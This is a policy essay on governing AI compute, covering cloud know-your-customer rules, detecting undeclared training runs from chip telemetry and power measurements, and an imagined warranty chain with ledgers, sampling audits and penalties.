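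The provider would find out who runs the customer's company and who owns or controls it, and check the answers against government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include a listing on a US blacklist, money from an unclear source, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than leading models usually need.

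In Heim and colleagues' 2024 version, the customer also declares what kind of job it will run, and the provider compares the declaration with its usage records. An auditor's job in a warranty chain is similar, except that the provider measures the usage itself. They used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs to the US government.

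### The rule that Washington never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, would have required US providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and the provider knew or should have known about the run, the provider would have had to report it, along with the customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details.

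The provider would also have certified each year that its identification programme met the rule, and stated how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Such a count would have been unusual in an affirmation; no version of the diamond warranty, for example, requires a dealer to report how often it could not establish where a stone came from.

The bureau could only guess how many resellers there were, so it estimated that the rule would affect anywhere from 25 to 1,837 firms. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web-hosting companies, objected that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It also thought the bureau's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check was far too low, and cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review.

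That would be an absurd cost for somebody renting a server to host a blog, but for a customer about to spend $50 million on a training run, even $4,500 is less than a hundredth of one percent of the bill. The objection is therefore strong against the bureau's broad rule but weak against Egan and Heim's narrower one. The same is true of another of the coalition's objections, which quoted a presidential advisory committee's view that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. A hacker can rent a few servers under a false name and move on in a week, but a company that needs thousands of chips for three months has to deal with the provider's staff.

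The bureau has not finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025 the US government rescinded the 2023 executive order that was the source of the planned reports on training runs. The November 2026 rule gives operators a reason to identify large Chinese customers, but its threshold is based on the power of the chips, not the size of any training run.

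### What the provider can and can't see

Heim and colleagues consider three broad groups of information useful for such checks. Providers already collect most of the first two, but normally not the third.

| Information | An affirmation it bears on | How well the provider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment: names, owners, bank details, internet addresses | "No Chinese company controls us" | Partly, because shell companies can hide an owner |
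| Chips, hours, power and network use | "Our training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP" | Well, if the customer used no other provider |
| Code, data and purpose | "We did not train the model on data about viruses" | Hardly at all without seeing the customer's files |

Identity records are easy to collect, but customers can fake many of them. For a few very large customers, a provider could commission a report on the real owners, as banks do for risky clients. Such a report would probably have identified RiCloud AI's Chinese parent, since journalists were able to identify it.

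Chip-hours are much harder to fake, because they come from the provider's own billing system. They set an upper limit on the size of a training run. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore confirm that the customer stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without knowing anything about the job.

With more chips, the answer depends on how the customer used them. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent of their peak speed. At the speed assumed for the Jakarta racks, about 16,000 would be enough, partly because 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. The provider can narrow this range by measuring how heavily the customer uses the chips. But the total computation could still come from one large training run, five smaller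 ones or no training at all.

Contracts normally bar providers from looking at a customer's code or data, and their systems are often designed to prevent it. The 2023 executive order had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A provider could not have identified those models from its usage records.

### Telling training from other work

When a model answers a question, the data passes through it once. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chip's power use varies in a regular rhythm as these steps repeat. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level and exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot's traffic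 rises and falls with its users.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well a program can recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models and took the readings once a second. The program was right about whether a chip was training a model 98.2 percent of the time.

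This is less reassuring if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, the detector would catch nearly all of the 20 but would also flag about 30 legitimate jobs. The provider would have to question customers before it reported anyone. Those error rates are for 30-second samples, and a training run lasts weeks, so repeated sampling should remove many random errors, but it won't help with a legitimate job that happens to look like training.

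Some customers will also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining a detector to catch them. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, even when the disguise was new to it. This is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips, though their biggest test used eight. The detector did worst against new disguises that exploited knowledge of how it worked, catching 43 to 87 percent of them. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. A provider might therefore miss the first customer to use a new disguise, but could expect to stop the next one who tried it.

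Disguising a training run makes it slower and therefore more expensive. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried four disguises on a single chip, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If large runs slowed down as much, one that normally takes 90 days would take between 125 and about 290 days, and the customer would pay rent on the chips throughout. The extra rent might deter a startup, but a government that badly wanted the model could probably afford it.

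### When the provider is the one under suspicion

A customer who rents chips can change what the chips do but normally can't alter the readings that the provider collects. The provider, however, could edit its logs before giving them to an auditor as evidence for a signed affirmation that nobody trained a large model in its data centre. It could even replay an old log from a permitted job while the chips worked on something else.

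Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. An auditor could own such a probe, so the readings would not pass through the provider's software. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising a workload. The program detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even without earlier examples of them. For the fourth, the rate was 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent, but they wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the lower figures better indicate how the probe would perform against a disguise they had not anticipated.

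The experiment used one chip and fairly small models. In a data centre with 50,000 chips, an auditor would have to choose which cables to measure and would probably need staff on site.

### Confidential computing

Some customers want to keep their work secret from the provider as well. Confidential computing lets them run code in a protected part of the chip that the provider can't see inside. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, and cloud companies increasingly sell it as a feature.

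Confidential computing makes the third group of information in the table unavailable even to a provider that is willing to break its contract. The provider still knows who pays, how many chips the customer has and how much power they use. A rule based on the amount of compute can therefore still work fairly well, but compliance with a rule based on a model's purpose can no longer be checked directly.

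The same hardware might also help an honest customer. A protected chip can sign a statement about the software it ran, so a developer could in principle prove that it had performed a particular safety test without revealing the model. Customers can already buy the secrecy, but Heim and colleagues found that none of the several organisations working on such proofs had fully validated them in commercial use.

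### Locations, signed logs and proofs of training

A location check could confirm an affirmation about where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip is not in China. If the reply requires a secret key from inside the real chip, a dummy with a transplanted sticker could not answer. But the Jakarta racks would pass this test every day, because they never moved. Rahman and Tajdari say that researchers are still working to establish whether locating chips this way is feasible.

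Signed usage logs would guard against a provider that edits its records. Every recent Nvidia chip provides the readings, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work. Rahman and Tajdari call for three additions so that an outsider could trust the readings. The chip must protect them from the operator's software. It must sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from reusing an old log. And the operator must be unable to replace the monitoring program with a more permissive one. They present these additions as a task for hardware engineers, not something a provider can install today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also acknowledges that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready for use.

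Even perfect logs cover only the chips that send them. An operator with 10,000 chips could submit logs for 9,000 and use the rest for an undeclared run. An auditor could catch this by comparing the logs with the server maker's invoices, which would show how many chips the operator bought. The logs would in turn record how the chips were used, which the invoices can't confirm.

A proof of training would let a developer show that a training run took place as declared. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and snapshots of the model saved during the run. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one snapshot to the next. Heim and colleagues cite Choi and colleagues (2023), whose method for verifying training data requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. Choi and colleagues left a fully private version for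 later work.

Such a proof can't show that the declared run was the only one. To check that, the verifier would have to reconcile the customer's compute by subtracting the declared run from the provider's total. Suppose a customer used 10²⁶ FLOP and proves a training run of 4 × 10²⁵. The other 6 × 10²⁵ could have trained a second, larger model, or it could have gone to experiments and refinement of the first. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run, so an honest developer would leave a gap of about the same size.

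### Resellers and divided runs

The 2024 rule would have dealt with resellers through a short warranty chain. A US provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The reseller would have reported its customers' large training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports to the government. If there was evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

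The reseller knows who the final customer is, while the provider owns the machines and can measure how heavily they are used. Someone has to combine this evidence, but the reseller may not want to tell the provider who its best customers are, in case the provider decides to serve them directly.

US guidance already puts some pressure on resellers to find out who their users are. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the government told exporters in May 2025 to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. The law firm adds that data centres should not take "false comfort" in statements backed only by a customer's signature. They still need the signature, but it may not protect them if other evidence points to a violation.

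A customer could also stay below a threshold by dividing a run among several providers, one after another or at the same time. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that governments could probably detect this. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that each knows its customers, and that all of them report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The reports could use codes in place of names. They don't expect to stop every divided run, but they count it as a success if a customer has to spread the work so thinly that it takes three years or more, because the model will be out of date when it is finished.

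The argument is sensible, but Seferis and Fist reasoned through scenarios without testing the method on real providers. They also acknowledge that providers share reports only to a limited extent. The assumption about ten providers looks doubtful for runs somewhat below the very largest. Indosat, a telecoms company that few people would have listed among the world's ten most important cloud firms, has racks that could complete a tenth of Grok 4's training run in about four months.

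Technical progress may also make it easier to split a training run. Training across distant sites used to need constant communication between the sites. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication by a factor of about 500, although only with small models. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also treats such methods as a possible problem for rules based on compute.

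*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring customers whose use is below the threshold, partly to find divided runs. This would make detection easier, but it would greatly weaken the reply to the coalition's complaint about cost, because that reply relied on only a few very large customers facing the checks.

Providers may also be wary of sharing customer records because US competition law limits what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest that Congress could protect such exchanges. They also mention a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

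### Privacy and trade secrets

AI developers have good reason to worry about what their providers learn, because some providers also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from SpaceX, which trains its own models. A provider that classifies its customers' jobs could find out when a competitor has started training a new model and roughly how large it will be. The provider can already see much of this in the customer's bills, so the checks would reveal less new information than they seem to. It would still need strict rules about which employees could see the results.

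Rahman and Tajdari answer the privacy objection by saying that their readings reveal nothing about a customer's code, data or model weights. That is reasonable for readings of nine numbers a second, but less certain for a probe that takes 10 million measurements a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. An auditor using such a probe might therefore have to delete most of the detail before taking the recordings away.

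In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. But *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. Encryption and confidential computing could strengthen a customer's claim to privacy, though US courts have often held that people lose some protection for information they hand to another company. Providers have an obvious reason of their own to count chip-hours and measure power, because they do so for billing and maintenance, but they would find it harder to explain why they needed to know what a model was for.

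The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the government to spare providers such inquiries by letting them rely on customers' certifications about their AI models, much as oil insurers rely on affirmations about the price. This request is reasonable for a model's purpose, because the provider has little other evidence of it. It is much less reasonable for the size of a training run, because the provider knows how many chip-hours it billed. If a customer certifies that it used 10²⁵ FLOP but was billed for enough chip-hours to perform ten times that, the provider should at least have to ask what the rest was for.

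## A warranty chain for training runs, worked through

Nobody runs a warranty chain for AI training, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence, and forbids runs of any size that train a model for cyberattacks. Every firm between the server factory and the customer must sign an affirmation, keep the evidence for it and show both to an auditor. The country, the firms and their prices are imaginary, but the chips are ordinary H100s and many of the rules are already used in other trades.

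### A model from the pharmacy

US law on prescription drugs offers a better template than the diamond invoice, which describes a weight of stones rather than particular stones. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each seller gives the buyer a "transaction statement". Under the U.S. Code, the seller states that it has the required licence or registration, that it bought the drug from a firm that had one too, and that the previous owner supplied the same kind of statement. It also states that it has systems for checking products, and that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product, give false information or alter the drug's history.

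Each package, down to the smallest a pharmacy can buy, also has its own serial number. Under this law, "verification" means comparing that number with the one the manufacturer assigned. An inspector can therefore ask about a particular bottle, but can't do the same for a particular carat.

The law does not yet bind everyone. Its package-level rules formally took effect in November 2023, but Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk* explains that manufacturers, wholesalers and large pharmacies had different final deadlines in 2025. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives pharmacy companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians until 27 November 2027, 14 years after Congress passed the law.

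The drug trade, unlike the diamond trade, also has a well-documented case of false paperwork that ended in prison. Between April 2020 and September 2021, the two owners of Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, bought more than 28,000 bottles of HIV medicine on the black market and resold them with falsified documents. They ignored repeated objections from their own compliance director, according to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* (2026). Pharmacies looked at the bottles and complained, because some contained the wrong drug. The owners received prison sentences of 18 and 20 years.

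One of Safe Chain's suppliers bought bottles from patients on the street. These bottles could have genuine serial numbers, but the official trail ends with the patient because the law does not count handing medicine to a patient as a transaction. To avoid a similar gap, a chain for compute has to cancel the serial number of every chip an owner scraps. Otherwise a smuggler could put a scrapped chip's number on a dummy.

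The drug law also exempts transfers within a group of companies. A compute law should not copy this exemption, because Google DeepMind gets its computing through such transfers.

### Five affirmations

Each firm in the imaginary chain signs a different text, because each knows different things.

| Signer | Affirmation | Evidence the signer must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | "Our chip supplier gave us its affirmation for these chips. We built them into the servers listed by serial number and delivered those to the buyer and address named." | The supplier's affirmation, serial numbers read electronically from the chips, the carrier's delivery receipt |
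| Reseller | "We received every chip listed with the server maker's affirmation. We have delivered each one to the buyer named or still hold it." | That affirmation, lists of serial numbers in and out, a stock count, the buyer's ownership records |
| Data-centre operator | "The chips listed are in this building. Last month they could supply the chip-hours stated. We sold the stated share to customers who gave us affirmations, and we list the rest as idle or unexplained." | The suppliers' and customers' affirmations, usage logs, the power company's bills |
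| Cloud reseller | "We bought these chip-hours from the operators named and sold them to the customers named, each of whom gave us an affirmation." | The operators' bills, its own invoices, customers' identity and ownership records |
| Customer | "We and all companies under the same control used the chip-hours listed, from all providers. No training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. We did not train a model for cyberattacks or pass computing time to anyone else." | Bills from every provider, a log of jobs, snapshots of each large model during training |

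None of the affirmations contains the phrase "to the best of our knowledge". An operator should know what is in its own building, and a reseller should know where it sent a server. The phrase would be fair if a firm were affirming another firm's conduct, but in this design each firm affirms only its own. The server maker, for instance, affirms nothing about how anyone will use the chips.

The customer signs a promise before the work starts and a report every three months after that. The reports matter more because by then there are bills to compare them with. A customer that has changed its plans since signing the promise also has to either admit it or lie when the next report is due.

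The two halves of the chain meet at the operator, which receives affirmations about chips, passed down from the factory, and affirmations about use from customers, so it keeps both ledgers.

A state has to make the warranty chain compulsory. The diamond trade could shut out dealers who refused to sign because enough buyers insisted on the affirmation, but an AI developer who dislikes the questions would rent from an operator who doesn't ask any. The country in the example therefore licenses everyone who sells or rents out large amounts of compute, and makes it an offence to do so without the affirmations.

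### The chip ledger

Suppose the operator has bought 8,240 H100s since it opened. At the end of June its first ledger looks like this.

| Serial numbers | Received from | Where they are now | Matching record elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Server maker | Hall 1 | Server maker's shipping list |
| 5,001 to 8,000 | Reseller | Hall 2 | Reseller's sales list |
| 8,001 to 8,160 | Reseller | Returned as faulty | Server maker's repair log |
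| 8,161 to 8,240 | Reseller | Sold to a university | University's own ledger |

That leaves 8,000 chips in the building, in 1,000 servers of eight. Auditors can use this ledger to detect a swap, which they couldn't do with a count of carats. If the operator sells 100 of its chips to a smuggler and replaces them with 100 from an unknown dealer, the total is still 8,000, but 100 of the serial numbers in the building have no affirmation and 100 of those in the ledger are missing.

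The last column provides the main check, because an operator can write anything in the first three but its entries must match the server maker's repair log. The comparison fails if both firms lie, or if they are in different countries and no auditor is allowed to see both sets of books. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip, and thought a group of governments might have to run it because no single inspector could follow the chips around the world. If a chip went missing on its way to the first owner, whoever held it last would be responsible.

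### A month of chip-hours

In the second ledger the operator accounts for time. June has 720 hours.

| June | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (8,000 chips × 720 hours) | 5,760,000 |
| Sold under customers' affirmations | 5,000,000 |
| Idle | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 260,000 |

The unexplained hours are 4.5 percent of the total, equivalent to 361 chips running all month. At 40 percent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips could have performed about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP (twice that with 8-bit numbers). The 16-bit figure is slightly more than the 3.1 × 10²³ that Shavit gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, but less than half a percent of the 10²⁶ limit.

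The auditor should therefore ask about the gap without assuming a crime, since a billing error or an engineer's forgotten experiment could explain it. Even the whole building, running all month at the same speed, could perform only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one operator's monthly ledger can't show that somebody broke the limit. It provides a reliable figure that someone else can add to figures from other months and buildings.

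A dishonest operator would hide the gap by adding the 260,000 hours to the idle row. To check that row, the auditor needs a record the operator did not write, such as the power bill. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts when working and a quarter of that when idle. Running those hours in secret would add about 244 megawatt-hours to the month's consumption, or just under 4 percent. Power use may vary enough between jobs to hide that difference, so the auditor would also want usage logs that the operator can't edit, which today's chips don't provide.

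### The lie that balances

One of the operator's customers rents a million chip-hours in June and says it is designing medicines, but it is training a model to break into computer networks. The operator bills for a million hours and the customer affirms that number. The run, at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is far below the limit, and the power company's figures are as expected.

The customer lied about something the ledgers do not count, so every total is still correct. More accurate ledgers would not help, because the evidence is in the customer's code and data, which the operator normally cannot see.

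An employee might report the customer, or a victim might find the model in use. A public authority could then demand the training data and the snapshots that the customer was supposed to keep. The authority would need the legal power to search and compel answers, which only a state can grant. The affirmation would still be useful, because the company signed a specific statement and can't easily claim it misunderstood the rules.

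### Forty-three true statements

Another customer wants to train a model above the limit without a licence, so it rents from many operators. Each operator keeps its sales to any one customer within 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. That is about 758 H100s, which perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 43 such allotments, or 22 with 8-bit numbers. A customer willing to wait a year needs only 11, even without 8-bit numbers. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs about $140 million, but no operator in the 90-day version receives more than about $3.3 million.

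All 43 operators can truthfully affirm that they stayed within the threshold and that their ledgers balance. Only the customer's affirmation that it has listed its use with all providers is false, and no operator can detect this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as usable today but notes that nobody adds them up across providers. A meter built into each chip might solve this, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to deploy it widely enough.

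The US government has previously written a cap that applied across all sellers. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, one exception in the now rescinded AI Diffusion Rule let a foreign buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year from all exporters combined. But the exception relied on a certification from the buyer, the only party with a reason to misstate the total.

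Combining the allotments into one training run is harder than renting them. Typically, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then merge their results. Chips in one building exchange results over very fast connections, but sites in different countries may have only the internet. If the sites merge less often because of this, their copies drift apart and some computation is wasted. If a quarter of the computation were wasted, the customer would need 58 allotments.

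These obstacles remain but are shrinking. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes startups that trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The models were small and did worse on tests than others of their size. But one project merged its results only once every 38 minutes, which gives a provider little traffic to notice.

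In this design, a government office adds the 43 figures together. It gives each customer a number tied to the company's ultimate owner. Every quarter, operators report any customer that used more than a million chip-hours, which would cost $2 million at $2 an hour. Most hospitals and universities would fall below that threshold, but each of the 43 allotments would be reported, at about 1.6 million chip-hours. The office tells an operator only whether a customer has reached the limit. Operators never see each other's customers, which addresses their concerns about competition law.

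The customer could respond by renting 700,000 chip-hours from each of about 100 operators, or by setting up a shell company for each contract. Splitting the run among more operators makes the training harder, and there may not be 100 suitable ones. Shell companies are the bigger danger, because the office can only add up accounts that it knows belong together. To identify those accounts, it needs access to company registers and bank records, which is another thing only a state can provide.

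If training across many small sites became easy, the office would need harsher tools, and the scheme would no longer rely much on invoices. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of clusters that escape monitoring, or lowering their maximum size, which would make tracking more intrusive. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies.

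### Switching on the servers

Suppose the ledgers list 1,000 servers, but the operator has sold 100 of them to a smuggler and put dummies in their place. An inspector who only counts boxes, however carefully, will get 1,000 and find nothing wrong.

Her colleague picks 20 servers at random and switches them on. The chance that the first one works is 90 percent, and the chance that all 20 work is about 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. So her colleague has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one dummy after testing 2 percent of the servers.

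That result depends heavily on the number of dummies. If the operator replaced only 10 servers, testing 20 would find a dummy just 18 percent of the time, and the inspector would have to test about 200 for a 90 percent chance. Sampling is good at catching large frauds, which matter most for a limit on large training runs.

The check also depends on who draws the sample. US water companies have to check a sample of pipes for lead, and *Don't look now* (2026) criticises the rule because it lets the company draw the sample itself, where no outsider can check the draw. If a crew can't get access to a pipe, the rule has the company select another at random, so the company can avoid digging up a pipe by reporting that nobody was home. An operator might similarly say that server 614 can't be inspected because an important client is using it, and the inspector should then count it as a dummy until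 she has seen it run.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to draw a sample that neither side can rig. The firm under audit first files a digital fingerprint of its complete list with several independent computers. A few seconds later, a public service run by many organisations publishes a random number. That number determines the sample, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The method has to stop a firm from secretly filing several lists and showing the auditor only the one whose sample turned out best for the firm. With five lists to choose from, the operator's chance of going undetected in the 20-server test would rise from 12 percent to 47 percent.

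Karamuk and colleagues designed this for data, which a firm can't change once it has filed the fingerprint. But an operator who learns the 20 numbers on Monday can borrow 20 real servers by Tuesday, so the inspectors should already be in the hall when the random number comes out.

The test must also be able to detect the fault. An inspector can't detect a lead lining by looking at the outside of a water pipe, and can learn about as little about the chips inside a server from a light on its front. The inspector should give each machine a calculation that only eight real H100s could finish in the time allowed, and read the chips' serial numbers electronically.

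Even a perfectly drawn sample can't reveal servers that are missing from the firm's list. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a sample shows the quality of what the firm listed, and that other evidence has to show that the list is complete. The server maker's shipping list provides that evidence for chips, but there may be no list for a building that nobody has declared.

Private auditors could do the electrical part of this work well, but they can't insist on entering without notice or stop an operator from moving a server while they wait to be let in. For that, they need either a legal right or an official with them.

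### What a false statement has to cost

A firm that cares only about money will be honest if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it gains by lying. The operator's 260,000 unexplained chip-hours would bring in $520,000 at $2 each. The penalty must therefore exceed $5.2 million if the auditor has a 10 percent chance of noticing, or about $590,000 if the chance is 88 percent.

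Karamuk and colleagues calculate slightly lower penalties, nine times the gain at a 10 percent chance of detection and 19 times at 5 percent, because they assume that a cheat who gets caught also loses the gain. That assumption holds if a court can confiscate the operator's fees, but not if a customer has copied the finished model to a server abroad, so the multiples of 10 and 20 are safer.

US export penalties suggest what a state might charge. The maximum administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the imaginary country copied this, a reseller that makes a 10 percent margin on a false sale would lose money on average once its chance of detection exceeded 5 percent. The operator with the secret hours is harder to deter because its chips would otherwise have stood idle, so nearly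 all of the $520,000 is profit. A fine of twice that amount would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50 percent.

Those are maximum fines. The equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million over roughly $126 million of transactions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials*. But LexBlog notes that most settlements are lower, often much lower. If a typical fine were a fifth of the maximum, the reseller's break-even chance of detection would rise from 5 to 25 percent. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and pending legislation could raise fines further.

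A fine may not deter the customer. If a startup expects an illegal model to be worth $1 billion and sees a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, which the startup doesn't have. For such a company the penalty has to be prison for its managers, as at Safe Chain, or the loss of its access to chips. The US can deny a firm its export privileges, which also makes it illegal for other businesses to take part in export transactions with that firm. A trade body can expel a member, but it can't force other businesses to stop dealing with that member.

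### Auditors and liability

The government office appoints the auditors and assigns them to operators at random, because auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories could not choose them. The office pays the auditors from a levy of one cent per chip-hour sold. The operator in the example would pay $50,000 a month, or half a percent of its revenue, which should be enough to fund a serious audit. A second team repeats a fifth of the tests.

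Operators will object, with some justification, to strangers walking through their data halls. The auditors need to see serial numbers, bills and power records, but not customers' code. Only the office receives all the ledgers. An auditor sees the ledgers of the firm under audit and the matching entries of its suppliers and customers.

Each firm is fully liable for what is in its own ledger. If 100 chips are missing, the operator pays, whether or not a manager knew. This is harsh on an honest firm with dishonest warehouse staff, but only the firm can watch its warehouse. The Super Micro case also shows how hard it is to establish what a large company knew.

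A firm that relied on another firm's affirmation gets a safe harbour only if it did more than file the document. An operator has to check the customer's owner against the register, report chip-hours on time and follow up anything odd in the usage records. If it does all this and the customer lied about its purpose, the customer alone is liable. If the operator billed for ten times the computing that the customer affirmed and asked no questions, it shares the penalty. The safe harbour for oil insurers required less and gave them little reason to investigate.

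This may push small operators out of the market, as it did some small fuel producers. An operator with 200 chips can't afford a lawyer to study every customer's ownership. The design could exempt such small operators from most of the rules, since 200 H100s would need about 40 years to reach the limit at the speed assumed here. But the chip ledger has to include them, or smugglers would set up many small operators.

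### What only a state can supply

Firms can write the affirmations, keep both ledgers, match them every month and question customers whose bills look odd. The remaining tasks in this chain need public authority.

| Task | Why private firms can't do it alone |
|---|---|
| Making affirmations compulsory | Customers can go to an operator that doesn't ask |
| Keeping the register of chips | Firms can't demand rivals' sales records |
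| Adding up each customer's use | Competitors can't safely share customer lists |
| Tracing ultimate owners | Registers and bank records may be closed to them |
| Appointing auditors and collecting the levy | The firm under audit would otherwise choose and pay |
| Entering buildings without notice | An owner can refuse a private visitor |
| Seizing code and data | A contract gives no power of search |
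| Imprisonment, and exclusion from the chip trade | Expulsion from a trade body binds only its members |
| Finding undeclared sites | They appear in nobody's ledger |

The last task could be the most expensive. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over sites of 16 chips each, it would take 2,649 inspections a year if inspectors always recognise a site when they visit it, and 5,297 if they recognise it half the time. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figures are 24,112 and 48,224. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. So a large country could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP with an inspectorate of ordinary size, but a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might need a new agency as busy as OSHA.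 These estimates assume that the inspectors know how large the hidden sites are, and the numbers rise if they don't.

Declared chips need fewer inspections. Shavit calculated that inspectors who checked about 6,000 of the world's 10 million chips each year would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. But this assumes that every chip occasionally stores traces of the models it trains, and that a government has the right to inspect them.

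A single state can do all of this only within its own borders. If 20 of the 43 operators are in countries that don't send their figures to the office, the office sees only 23 allotments, or about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and has no reason to think the customer is near the limit.
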